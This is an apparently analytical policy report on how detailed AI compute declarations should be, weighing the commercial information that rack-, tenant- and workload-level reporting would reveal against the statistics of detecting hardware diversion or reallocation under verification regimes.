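# How detailed should compute declarations be? Commercial confidentiality against the detection of diversion

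## What is a compute declaration, and what is its accounting unit?

A compute declaration is a formal statement by a company or state of how much AI computing power ("compute") it holds, where that compute is and, in some schemes, what it is used for. The company or state that makes the declaration is the declarant, and the body or foreign government that checks it is the verifier. A declaration's accounting unit is the smallest thing for which it gives a separate figure. That might be a single chip or a site with several buildings and more than a hundred thousand chips.

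Compute declarations rely on AI's need for physical hardware. Building and running the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips working for months, and these chips take up space, draw power, and can't be copied the way data can. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a group of independent scientists, identifies computing power as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do.

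An agreement that limited AI training would have to start from where the chips are, and searches from outside can locate only some of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch was searching only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under control through declarations that states make when they join, with detection used to find whatever the declarations omit.

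Export rules create a similar need. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using chips remotely in third-country data centers. The rule's test is how much computing power a data center supplies to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. According to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers a change of use after the original export. Applying the test requires some account of who uses how much capacity, and where.

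### Measuring capacity

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them tells a verifier little. US export control therefore uses total processing performance (TPP), which weights a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The factor of 2 is there because each step is two operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that became the industry's standard for comparison, performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this amount as its basic unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI gets nearly the same unit by comparing 8-bit speeds, which lets it add up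 chips from different makers. It counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The same chip can count as two different numbers of H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for its Rubin chip gives a speed of 17,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That makes a TPP of 140,000, or 8.8 H100-equivalents. On 16-bit numbers the chip's speed is 4,000 trillion, or 4.0 times the H100's. US rules use the higher TPP. The draft treaty defines its unit by the H100's 16-bit speed "or" by its TPP, so a declarant could defend either figure until someone settles which measure applies.

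Rules with thresholds set in TPP apply to even small amounts of new hardware. In January, BIS (2026) made a TPP below 21,000 one of the conditions for considering chip exports to China case by case. A single Rubin chip has more than six times that TPP. The November rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for a data center or several linked ones, which takes 86 Rubin chips to cross.

### The ladder of units

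A rack is a cabinet of servers. NVIDIA's current rack system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin chips with connections so fast that they work as one machine. NVIDIA also sells the same chip in servers of eight. Racks sit in a data hall, which is a room in a data center building, and a campus is a single site with one or more buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are near each other, using 10 km as a rule of thumb. A cloud region covers a larger area with several sites, whose capacity a cloud company sells under the region's name. Customers usually choose a region without learning which building runs their work.

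The table assumes 100 racks to a hall, 20 halls to a campus and three campuses to a region. Real sites vary widely.

| Accounting unit | Rubin chips | H100-equivalents (by TPP) | Approximate site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 8.8 | 3.6 kW |
| Server | 8 | 71 | 29 kW |
| Rack | 72 | 637 | 260 kW |
| Data hall | 7,200 | 63,700 | 26 MW |
| Campus | 144,000 | 1.27 million | 520 MW |
| Cloud region | 432,000 | 3.8 million | 1.6 GW |

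The power column is a rough estimate. NVIDIA's datasheet gives no power figure for the rack, but its performance projections for a smaller Rubin system assume 1,800 watts per chip. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site, including servers, networking and cooling, draws roughly twice the power of its chips, and the column multiplies the two figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* put the previous generation of racks at about 120 kW each and the generation planned for 2027 at up to 600 kW. Because racks differ so much between generations, a declaration that counts them without naming the model would soon lose its meaning.

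A campus the size of the one in the table would be close to the largest in the world today. The record for a single site in Epoch AI's data was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and it has doubled every seven months. At that pace, it would now be somewhat above a million. The largest planned site that Epoch AI (2026) tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW for its computing equipment alone in 2028, more than four times the power of the campus in the table.

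Compute declarations should not use megawatts as their unit, because computing capacity per megawatt differs too much from chip to chip, even though an outsider can estimate a site's power from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW for computing equipment. That is nearly a fifth of the power planned for Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, but the Huawei campus has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

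The ladder also follows physical boundaries, which networks can cross. Chips in distant buildings may work on a single task, and buildings on one campus may not be connected to each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the data center, which is a facility, from the cluster, which is computing equipment under one party's control and may span many locations. The term "linked data centers" in the November export rule is an attempt to put the cluster's boundary into law.

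### Borders and diversion

Nuclear inspectors use a similar bounded account, the material balance area, for which the operator measures everything that enters, leaves and remains. The opening stock, plus arrivals, minus departures, should equal the closing stock, and any difference needs an explanation. The same arithmetic applies to chips. If the campus in the table opens a quarter with 144,000 chips, receives 7,200 and ships out 3,600, it should close with 147,600. A count of 147,528 would leave 72 chips, or one rack, to explain. The accounting unit sets the borders of these areas, and movements within a border do not appear in the accounts.

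Diversion means moving declared capacity to a use or place that the declaration does not show. In the simplest case, somebody removes the hardware and sets it up elsewhere, which a physical count can catch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that foreign inspectors count the chips in data centers and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave.

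Counting chips can't detect reallocation in place, where the hardware stays put and only its workload or user changes. An operator can do this in minutes, and every chip will still be present at the next inspection. Cloud companies routinely do it for legitimate reasons. To detect diversion of this kind, a verifier needs compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe in steps. The data center keeps a registry of the work its chips have done. The verifier tests the registry, for instance by re-running some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The data center then shows that the declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation.

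Finally, a declarant may add capacity without declaring it. This stretches the word "diversion", since nothing declared has moved, but it also leaves computing power that the verifier does not know about. The added capacity may be a new row of racks in a known building or an entire hidden site, which Baker and colleagues treat as separate things to check. Koopmanschap and Barten instead divide the problem by the age of the chips. A verifier can follow new chips from the few factories that make them, but has to search for chips already in circulation. A finer accounting unit may expose extra racks in a declared hall, but it does not help find an undeclared site.

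### Four dimensions of detail

So far, "detail" has meant spatial detail, represented by the rungs of the ladder. A declaration can also vary in detail over time, in the attributes it lists and in the precision of its numbers, and it can be more detailed in some of these respects than in others.

The interval between reports matters because new hardware can finish a large training run within it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require an updated register every 90 days. It would also ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a deliberately cautious limit somewhat below the total for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take two years to reach that limit. At the same fraction of its peak speed, a single Rubin rack would take about 18 days. An operator with 2,000 racks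 could divert one just after filing a report, finish a prohibited run, and return the rack to its declared work about ten weeks before the next report. Both reports would be true on the day they were filed. The treaty would also require 14 days' notice before any transfer of chips, but that rule would not apply because no chip would have moved.

A unit's attributes are the details a declaration records about it, such as its chip model, serial number, interconnect (the wiring that joins chips into one machine), tenant and workload. Serial numbers let a verifier check that the chips in a hall are the same ones as at the last inspection. Recording the tenant can reveal reallocation in place, such as when chips stay where they are but go to a different user. A register that listed only owners would miss that change. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the computing power they use,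 and Epoch AI's ownership estimates attribute that capacity to the cloud companies. Epoch AI's list of record-setting sites has separate columns for owner and user, and it gives SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user.

Precision is the easiest dimension to overlook. If the operator of the example campus may round to the nearest 10,000 chips, it reports 140,000 for anything from 135,000 up to 145,000. The 10,000 chips in that range would fill nearly 139 racks. A declaration that lists every hall separately could still hide a good deal if it gives only a range for each.

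### Who reads the declaration

The same figures can harm a declarant more or less depending on who reads them. Anyone can read a public register, including competitors, investors and journalists. A filing with the declarant's own government goes to officials who may already hold the site's building permits and export licenses. An international body may promise secrecy, but it has to employ people from many countries, and declarants most fear disclosure to a rival state.

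A declaration may also reach bodies outside the developer's own country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system where developers notify either their host government or an international body before a large training run. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a joint technical body receives chip registers and passes information about declared training runs to both the United States and China, so an American developer would have to assume that China learns of its runs.

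Experts disagree about how much harm could come from declaring basic facts such as a data center's owner, location or capacity. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of who owns which data centers as much less sensitive than declarations of use, which in their scheme would cover model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training code. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is warier, and sees the tension between transparency and security as most acute where even location or capacity could reveal something strategic. The accounting unit may explain part of the disagreement. Outsiders already estimate the capacity of whole campuses from satellite images, so an official total adds little to what a rival knows. Declaring which customer has which rack would reveal more, because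 satellite images can't show that.

### One campus, declared twice

Suppose the operator of the campus in the table declares only its total compute, 144,000 Rubin chips or 1.27 million H100-equivalents. Some weeks later, the operator moves 50 racks, almost 32,000 H100-equivalents, from a declared chatbot service to a secret training project. The declared total is still correct, because the number of chips on the campus hasn't changed.

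If the operator had instead filed 2,000 lines, one for each rack, giving the rack's position, connections, tenant and type of work, 50 of those lines would be false after the switch. An inspector could pick any line and ask to see what that rack was running. The lines would have to include the tenant or the workload for this to work, because the switch did not change any rack's position or chip count. But anyone who obtained the 2,000 lines would also learn how much each customer rents, how the operator connects its machines and where it has left room for the next delivery.

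## What would a more detailed declaration reveal about a company?

By combining a more detailed declaration with other information, an outsider could work out who a company's customers are and what they pay, how the company builds its systems, and where it will expand next. Few lines in the declaration would be secrets in themselves. A rack count for one hall, for example, means little until somebody reads it alongside a contract announcement, a securities filing or last quarter's count.

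### Customers

A declaration with a field for the tenant would reveal a company's customers, and replacing their names with codes may not hide them for long. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, identifies its largest customers only by letter in its quarterly reports. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reproduces a table from one of these reports, in which "Customer A" accounts for 70% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* names Microsoft as the source of about 67% of that year's revenue and shows that no other customer reached 10%. Customer A's nine-month share was about $2.5 billion, nearly half of the year's $5.1 billion, so Customer A must have been Microsoft.

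The same deduction doesn't yet work for 2026. CoreWeave warns that the same letter may stand for different customers in different periods. Customer A's share was 67% in the third quarter of 2025 and 24% a year later, but Sean points out that this doesn't show that one buyer is cutting back. A declarant could shuffle its codes in the same way, but this would also hide changes of tenant from a verifier looking for reallocation in place.

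The timing of changes in a company's declarations can identify a customer even if the declarations don't name tenants. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, SpaceX named Anthropic as a customer at its Colossus and Colossus II sites, with capacity "ramping in May and June 2026" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If SpaceX had also been declaring how many racks it rented out in each hall, the halls where that number jumped between April and July would probably have been Anthropic's.

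A declaration of racks by tenant can also reveal what a company pays per chip. Often only the contract's value is public, and the declaration would supply the chip count, so anyone could calculate the price. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covers 325,000 Nvidia chips at $1.25 billion per month. That is about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 an hour, averaged over whatever mix of chips Anthropic gets.

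### Architecture

Chip models, rack counts and interconnect would reveal the largest cluster a company can use for one training run. A thousand Rubin racks on one network hold 72,000 chips. At half their peak 8-bit speed, these chips would perform about 4.9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. A rival who saw these three fields could estimate how large the company's next model might be, months before its release.

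A workload field would add the split between training models and serving them, which means running finished models for users. Operators could fill in this field without reading their customers' code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cloud companies can probably recognize large-scale training and estimate how much compute it uses from billing records and basic hardware data. The companies could not confirm details such as what data a customer trains on without seeing the customer's code or data.

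The split is valuable to rivals because it shows how much a company is investing in its next model compared with serving its current users. A sudden move toward training may mean a new model is coming. Outsiders know little about this today. Epoch AI's *FAQ* divides the largest technology companies' AI computing into cloud rental, internal AI labs and AI features in products, but says the group's researchers can't tell which of the three takes the most.

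How much the chip model reveals depends on the company. CoreWeave already states in its annual report that all its GPUs come from Nvidia, as its customers' contracts require. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, and the share of those chips in their data halls would show how far they can do without Nvidia, which Nvidia would like to know before negotiating prices. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software the company built to assign work to these chips, which Anthropic says took years of significant investment. A list of racks by chip model and workload would show competitors many of those assignments.

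### Deployment plans

Two successive reports show how fast a site's stock of chips is growing. If they also list empty rack positions, a reader can estimate when the site will be full. Delivery dates and manufacturers' names would show which suppliers a company depends on. CoreWeave reports that its three largest suppliers accounted for 23%, 20% and 17% of its purchases in 2025, but it doesn't name them. If a manufacturer issues serial numbers in sequence, a reader could also estimate its total output from the numbers at a few sites.

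Competitors gain most from plans they learn about early. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). So by the time chips appear in a register of installed hardware, the decision to buy them may be more than a year old. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for 14 days' notice of chip transfers, which would give competitors hardly any more warning. A declaration that listed orders or planned data halls would be much more sensitive.

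### A campus with two tenants

Suppose a cloud company called Alder owns a campus with 20 halls, each with room for 100 Rubin racks. The campus has two tenants, Birch and Cedar. Birch, a publicly traded AI developer, announced in April that it would rent more capacity there and pay Alder $486 million a month from July. Cedar is privately owned and has announced nothing. The table shows what Alder would declare for the end of March and the end of June at each level of detail. All the figures are invented.

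| Level of detail | End of March | End of June |
|---|---|---|
| Campus total | 1,700 racks | 1,850 racks |
| Halls | 17 full, 3 empty | 18 full, 1 half full, 1 empty |
| Halls with tenants | Birch 1,200 racks, Cedar 500 | Birch 1,350 racks, Cedar 500 |
| Racks with network and workload | Birch: 1,000 joined for training, 200 serving. Cedar: 500 serving | Birch: 1,000 joined for training, 350 serving. Cedar: 500 serving |
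| Chips with serial numbers | 122,400 numbers | 133,200 numbers, with 1,800 of the March numbers replaced |

From the campus totals, a competitor learns that Alder added 150 racks, or 10,800 chips, in three months.

The hall figures also show how much room is left. Since every full hall holds 100 racks, the campus must hold 2,000, and 150 places remain. At the current pace, Alder will fill them by the end of September. A rival cloud company now knows that Alder will soon have nothing left to offer customers at this campus. It can also guess that the new racks are for Birch, because they arrived just after Birch's announcement.

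Adding tenants to the declaration reveals Birch's price to any reader. Birch's 1,350 racks hold 97,200 chips, so it pays $5,000 per chip per month. Cedar might be the most interested reader, because if it pays $6,000 for each of its 36,000 chips, it is spending $36 million a month more than it would at Birch's rate and will surely ask for a discount. Replacing tenants' names with codes would not protect Birch, because the campus has only two tenants, and Cedar can find its own lines and know that the rest are Birch's. Cedar could even work out Birch's price from the campus total, by subtracting its own 500 racks and assuming that Birch rents all the others.

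If declarations were made at rack level, Birch's competitors would see its 1,000 joined racks and could estimate the size of its next training run. They would also see that the share of its racks used for serving rose from 17% to 26% in one quarter, so Birch is probably gaining users quickly or about to launch a product. Cedar's declaration would show that it has no racks joined for training, which would be embarrassing if it had told investors it was training a large model there.

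The serial numbers reveal little more about either tenant, but they may reveal how often Nvidia's chips fail. Alder replaced 1,800 of 122,400 chips in a quarter, or about 1.5%. If most of the replaced chips had broken down, Nvidia's competitors could estimate the failure rate from that figure.

### Competitors, rival states and attackers

Competitors would use prices and the split between training and serving, and some already have part of this information. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power and also compete with it. As Forlini reports, Anthropic warned investors that these companies may learn about its compute requirements and use that knowledge in their own strategies. Each supplier sees only the capacity it provides, but a declaration covering all of Anthropic's tenancies would reveal the rest to each of them. This harm probably fades, since prices and rack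 layouts soon go out of date.

A rival state would want to know how much computing power the other country has in total, how fast that is growing, and where the largest training clusters are. It would have little use for the rent that Birch pays. It could learn nearly all of what it wants from every company's declarations together, but only part of it from a single company's. Workload fields would also show the state's spies which halls are likely to hold the weights of the newest models. In a crisis, the same fields could help the state choose targets for sabotage.

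Thieves and saboteurs can easily find the address of a large campus without a declaration. CoreWeave lists break-ins and terrorist acts among the risks to its sites. A map of the halls would help an intruder somewhat, but advance notice of a transfer could be more dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment costs $26 billion per gigawatt of the power it uses, which works out at roughly $6 million for a Rubin rack. A thief who learned that Alder was about to receive 150 racks would know when and where to expect nearly $900 million worth of equipment. Transfer notices would therefore need the tightest protection from criminals, even though they are of little use to competitors.

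### What satellite images and permits already show

Some of this information is already public. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group explains how it estimates a site's computing power from outside. Researchers find the site through news reports, satellite images and its existing databases, and then look at the cooling equipment. A model based on the type of cooling unit, the number of fans and their diameter estimates how much heat the equipment can remove. This gives the site's IT power, which is the power available for computing equipment. The number of chips follows:

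Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for the other equipment in the servers and the data center. Together they come to about 1.74, based on one of Nvidia's recent racks. If a company hasn't disclosed its chip type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring about a quarter earlier.

The cooling model can be very accurate. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch AI could compare the model only with another estimate, its results were 77% to 118% of that estimate. These checks make the model look somewhat better than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted it to fit the reference data. Another analysis suggests that 80% of the model's estimates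 of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when researchers misidentify the equipment. Researchers first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers, and the model produced an impossible 1.5 GW for one building.

An estimate of Alder's campus that was off by a factor of 1.4 would put the 1,850 racks at about 1,320 or 2,590, even if it assumed the right chip model. An error that large would hide the 150 racks that Alder added in the second quarter. Exact quarterly totals would therefore give competitors a growth rate that they can't get from satellite images, while rounded totals would add very little.

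Coverage is a bigger limitation than accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten earlier reported that it covered 15% of chips. The new figure is much higher partly because a share of capacity gives more weight to sites with powerful new chips. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Outsiders would learn much more from a campus total in a country that publishes no permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes that future AI agreements use satellite images as one of several verification methods.

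Even a well-documented site has gaps in its public record. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s, names four types of Google chip, and projects growth to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. But it lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Epoch AI notes that agreements about who uses a data center, and how much of it, are often secret.

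### What companies tell investors

For the largest contracts, securities filings fill part of that gap. Before SpaceX published its prospectus in May 2026, Anthropic had arranged to use more than 300 MW at Colossus 1, as Verdict reported. The prospectus added the monthly payment, the end date of May 2029 and either side's right to leave with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) confirmed these terms. SpaceX also disclosed a workload when it told investors that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II. At these two sites, a declaration that named Anthropic as a tenant would reveal little, but its exact racks and what it runs on them would still be new information.

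Competitors can already tell from Anthropic's filings roughly how fast it intends to grow and which suppliers it depends on. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Further agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026 brought the total value of their deals to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amendment in November put Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The filings also disclose that leases worth $321.4 billion, signed by the end of June, will begin between 2026 and 2028.

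CoreWeave's annual report likewise names OpenAI and Meta as customers, with commitments of up to $6.5 billion and $14.2 billion respectively. But filings like these mostly give dollar amounts and seldom show which buildings or how many racks a customer gets. They also leave out smaller customers. CoreWeave's two largest customers accounted for 54% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its quarterly table doesn't break down the other 46%. Private companies such as Cedar may publish nothing.

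### Secrecy around new sites

Companies guard new sites much more closely. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that Eric Bonds, a sociologist in Virginia, and a research partner found non-disclosure agreements in at least 25 of the 31 data center projects they surveyed there. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most, local officials had signed such agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Developers also use intermediaries and take options on land before any public review, according to Quartz (2026). The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that the city of North Mankato, Minnesota, agreed to sign five minutes after the developer asked, and that its officials then could not name the technology company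 that might use the site.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Spotlight PA (2026) that these agreements protect companies' "competitive interest", as they do for restaurants and large stores. That is plausible while a company is still looking for land. The agreements also help developers bargain with local governments, since each county knows less about the project than the developer does. Some of this secrecy may be unnecessary. Microsoft has pledged to stop using such agreements with local governments, and in August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor banned them for data center projects that involve agencies under his control.

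A declaration of installed chips would come too late to reveal a company's search for land, because satellite images would already have shown the cleared ground and new roofs, often months earlier. But the name of the site's future user can stay secret for longer, and a field for the tenant's name would disclose it.

### What each level adds

In the United States, a rounded total for a large campus would add little to what the public can already find out. An exact total would also show how fast the campus is growing, which matters most if reports are frequent. Counts for each hall would reveal more, because they show how much room is left and make it easier to match new racks to announced contracts. The commercial harm would still be moderate if the operator has many customers and doesn't name them.

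Tenant, network and workload fields would add the most to what is already public. Public sources link customers to particular sites only for a few very large deals, and they almost never show how a customer divides its chips between training and serving. Serial numbers would reveal less about tenants but may expose information about manufacturers. Orders and planned halls would reveal the most about expansion, even in a declaration that gave only campus totals.

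The harm therefore depends more on what a declaration records about each unit than on the size of the unit. A list of Alder's 1,850 racks that gave only their positions and chip counts would not show a rival cloud company how many Birch rents. But that rival could calculate Birch's price per chip from a single campus total split between the two tenants.

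## How does the size of the unit change the chance of detecting diversion?

If hardware has left a site, a smaller accounting unit makes its absence much easier to detect, because an inspector can check a random sample of units instead of counting everything. If the chips stay in place but their work changes, the verifier has to estimate how much computing they did. Smaller units improve that estimate only if errors in different units are unrelated.

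The examples below use a campus with 20 halls of 70 Rubin racks each, for a total of 1,400 racks and 100,800 chips. The operator has secretly diverted 5% of this capacity, either by removing hardware or by running other work on it.

### Sampling racks

Suppose the operator has removed 70 of its 1,400 racks but still declares all 1,400. If the declaration lists each rack and its position, the inspector can pick racks at random and check that they are there, and one missing rack proves the declaration false.

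Let N be the number of racks on the list, n the number the inspector checks and d the number missing. Each missing rack has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the risk of failure that the verifier will accept, and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05. The formula then gives 1,400 × (1 − 0.05^(1/70)) = 58.7, so the inspector has to check 59 racks, or about 4% of the campus.

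The formula is slightly cautious because it treats the missing racks as independent of each other. The exact probability, which Bevill, Krieger and colleagues set out in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (2021), gives 58 racks rather than 59. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, also plans its samples with an approximation, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. For food inspections, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service's table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the chance of finding at least one violation in n samples as 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of items in violation. When v is 5%, this also gives 59 samples.

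The size of the campus drops out of the food inspectors' formula, and it hardly matters in the other one as long as the missing share stays the same. The number of missing racks matters a great deal:

| Racks missing | Chips missing | Racks to check for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1,330 |
| 10 | 720 | 363 |
| 70 | 5,040 | 59 |
| 140 | 10,080 | 30 |

In about 18 days, a single Rubin rack could reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If a verifier wants to detect the diversion of a single rack, sampling saves almost no work compared with checking every rack.

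The inspector can check so few racks only because the operator has listed them all. If the declaration gives a figure for each hall instead, the inspector has to count whole halls. An operator who expected this could take all 70 racks from one hall. With N = 20 and d = 1, the formula gives 19 halls, or 1,330 rack positions to count. If the declaration gives only a campus total, the inspector would have to count the whole campus, because an empty position proves nothing when the operator never declared a rack there.

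A sample of 59 also depends on the inspector choosing the racks after the operator has filed the list, and on the operator being unable to guess the choice or move racks between halls during the visit. Sampling does not help with undeclared sites.

The racks should also be alike. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the IAEA's usual formula assumes that all items contain the same amount of material, which is seldom quite true. Suppose 200 of the 1,400 racks are a newer model with twice the capacity. The operator can now divert the same amount of computing by taking 35 new racks instead of 70 old ones, and a random sample of 59 would detect this only 78% of the time. Nuclear inspectors address this problem by sorting similar items into groups, called strata, and sampling each group separately. Checking 17 of the new racks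 and 51 of the old ones would bring the chance of detection back to 95%. This requires the declaration to include one more attribute, the model of the rack in each position.

### A few chips from every rack

The operator could take the same 5,040 chips without removing any racks, by taking four chips from each of 840 racks and three from each of the other 560. Checking only that each rack was in its place would not reveal the diversion, even if an inspector visited all 1,400, but opening any one rack and counting its chips would.

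Between these extremes, the operator might empty 70 racks and leave the cabinets standing, or take half the chips from 140 racks. To have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion whichever pattern the operator uses, the inspector has to count all 4,248 chips in 59 racks. If the declaration listed chips by serial number, the inspector would need only to pick about 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The pattern of removal would no longer matter, because 5% of the listed chips would be missing in every case.

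Opening racks interrupts their work, so an inspector may prefer to estimate the number of chips from outside, for instance from a rack's power draw at full load. Small losses are then much harder to detect. Under the IAEA procedure that Bevill and colleagues describe, an item counts as defective only if its measured value is more than three standard deviations below the declared one, where the standard deviation is the typical size of the measurement error. If the standard deviation is 5% of the reading, the inspector would flag a rack that had lost 5% of its chips only 1.8% of the time. Measuring 59 such racks would give a 65% chance of flagging at least one. Raising this to 95% would take 169 racks, and measuring that many would give an honest operator a 20% chance of a false alarm.

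Bevill and colleagues therefore assume that the diverter chooses the pattern least likely to be detected, which could range from emptying a few items to taking a little from many. Nuclear inspectors combine methods to cover this range. In one of the paper's invented examples, inspectors make rough measurements of 14 out of 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, more precise measurements of 10 and very precise measurements of five. On the compute campus, an inspector could measure the power use of many racks and count the chips in a few.

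### Accounting for work

None of these checks can detect reallocation in place, because every rack and serial number will still be there. A declaration that lists each rack's workload lets the inspector sample again, and 59 racks would be enough if each check reliably showed what the rack was doing. But the operator could switch a diverted rack back to its declared work when an inspector arrives, so the verifier needs compute accounting for the whole reporting period. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips, each of which compares the site's total computing with the amount the declared work would require.

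One way is to count the hours when chips were active and assume that the operator worked efficiently:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It never reaches 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software, and that about 50% is common in training.

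A modest error in the assumed utilization can hide more compute than the operator in this example diverts. Suppose 100,000 chips are active for a week, or 16.8 million chip-hours. If the operator honestly ran its declared work at 40% utilization but the verifier assumes 50%, the verifier will calculate that the work needed only 13.4 million chip-hours, and the equivalent of 20,000 chips will seem to have done something else. If the verifier assumes 40% but the operator secretly reached 50%, the operator could have used those 20,000 chips for undeclared work, and the declared work would still appear to account for all the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilization that operators can achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it.

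Alternatively, the verifier can estimate operations from power, by multiplying the energy the chips used by the operations they perform per unit of energy. During training, chips often do the same calculation twice, because repeating it can be faster than fetching the stored result. The estimate therefore exceeds the useful operations that the operator declares, and the verifier has to limit the ratio between the two. Banning repeated calculations would simplify the accounting but make training considerably less efficient. The method is better suited to serving finished models, which normally involves no such repetition.

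The last approach is to match patterns. Each job has a characteristic pattern of power use or network traffic, which the verifier can learn by running the same job on similar hardware. Chip-hours count as explained if their pattern fits a declared job. Pattern matching might reveal a new algorithm that raises utilization, since the pattern would probably change too. But an operator might be able to fit a job into fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, and Baker and colleagues leave open how feasible that is.

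### Why power is an unreliable guide

A chip uses power to calculate, to move data and to stay switched on. The share used for calculation depends on the task and the number format. Running a chip faster raises its power use proportionally more than its output, and the best speed depends on cooling and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

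A power reading may therefore fit several explanations. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The first server's power use fits either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and the second's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. Each declaration is believable alone, so a verifier who checked the servers separately would miss the problem. The two declarations are suspicious together because the operator could have done twice as much of both tasks by swapping them between the servers.

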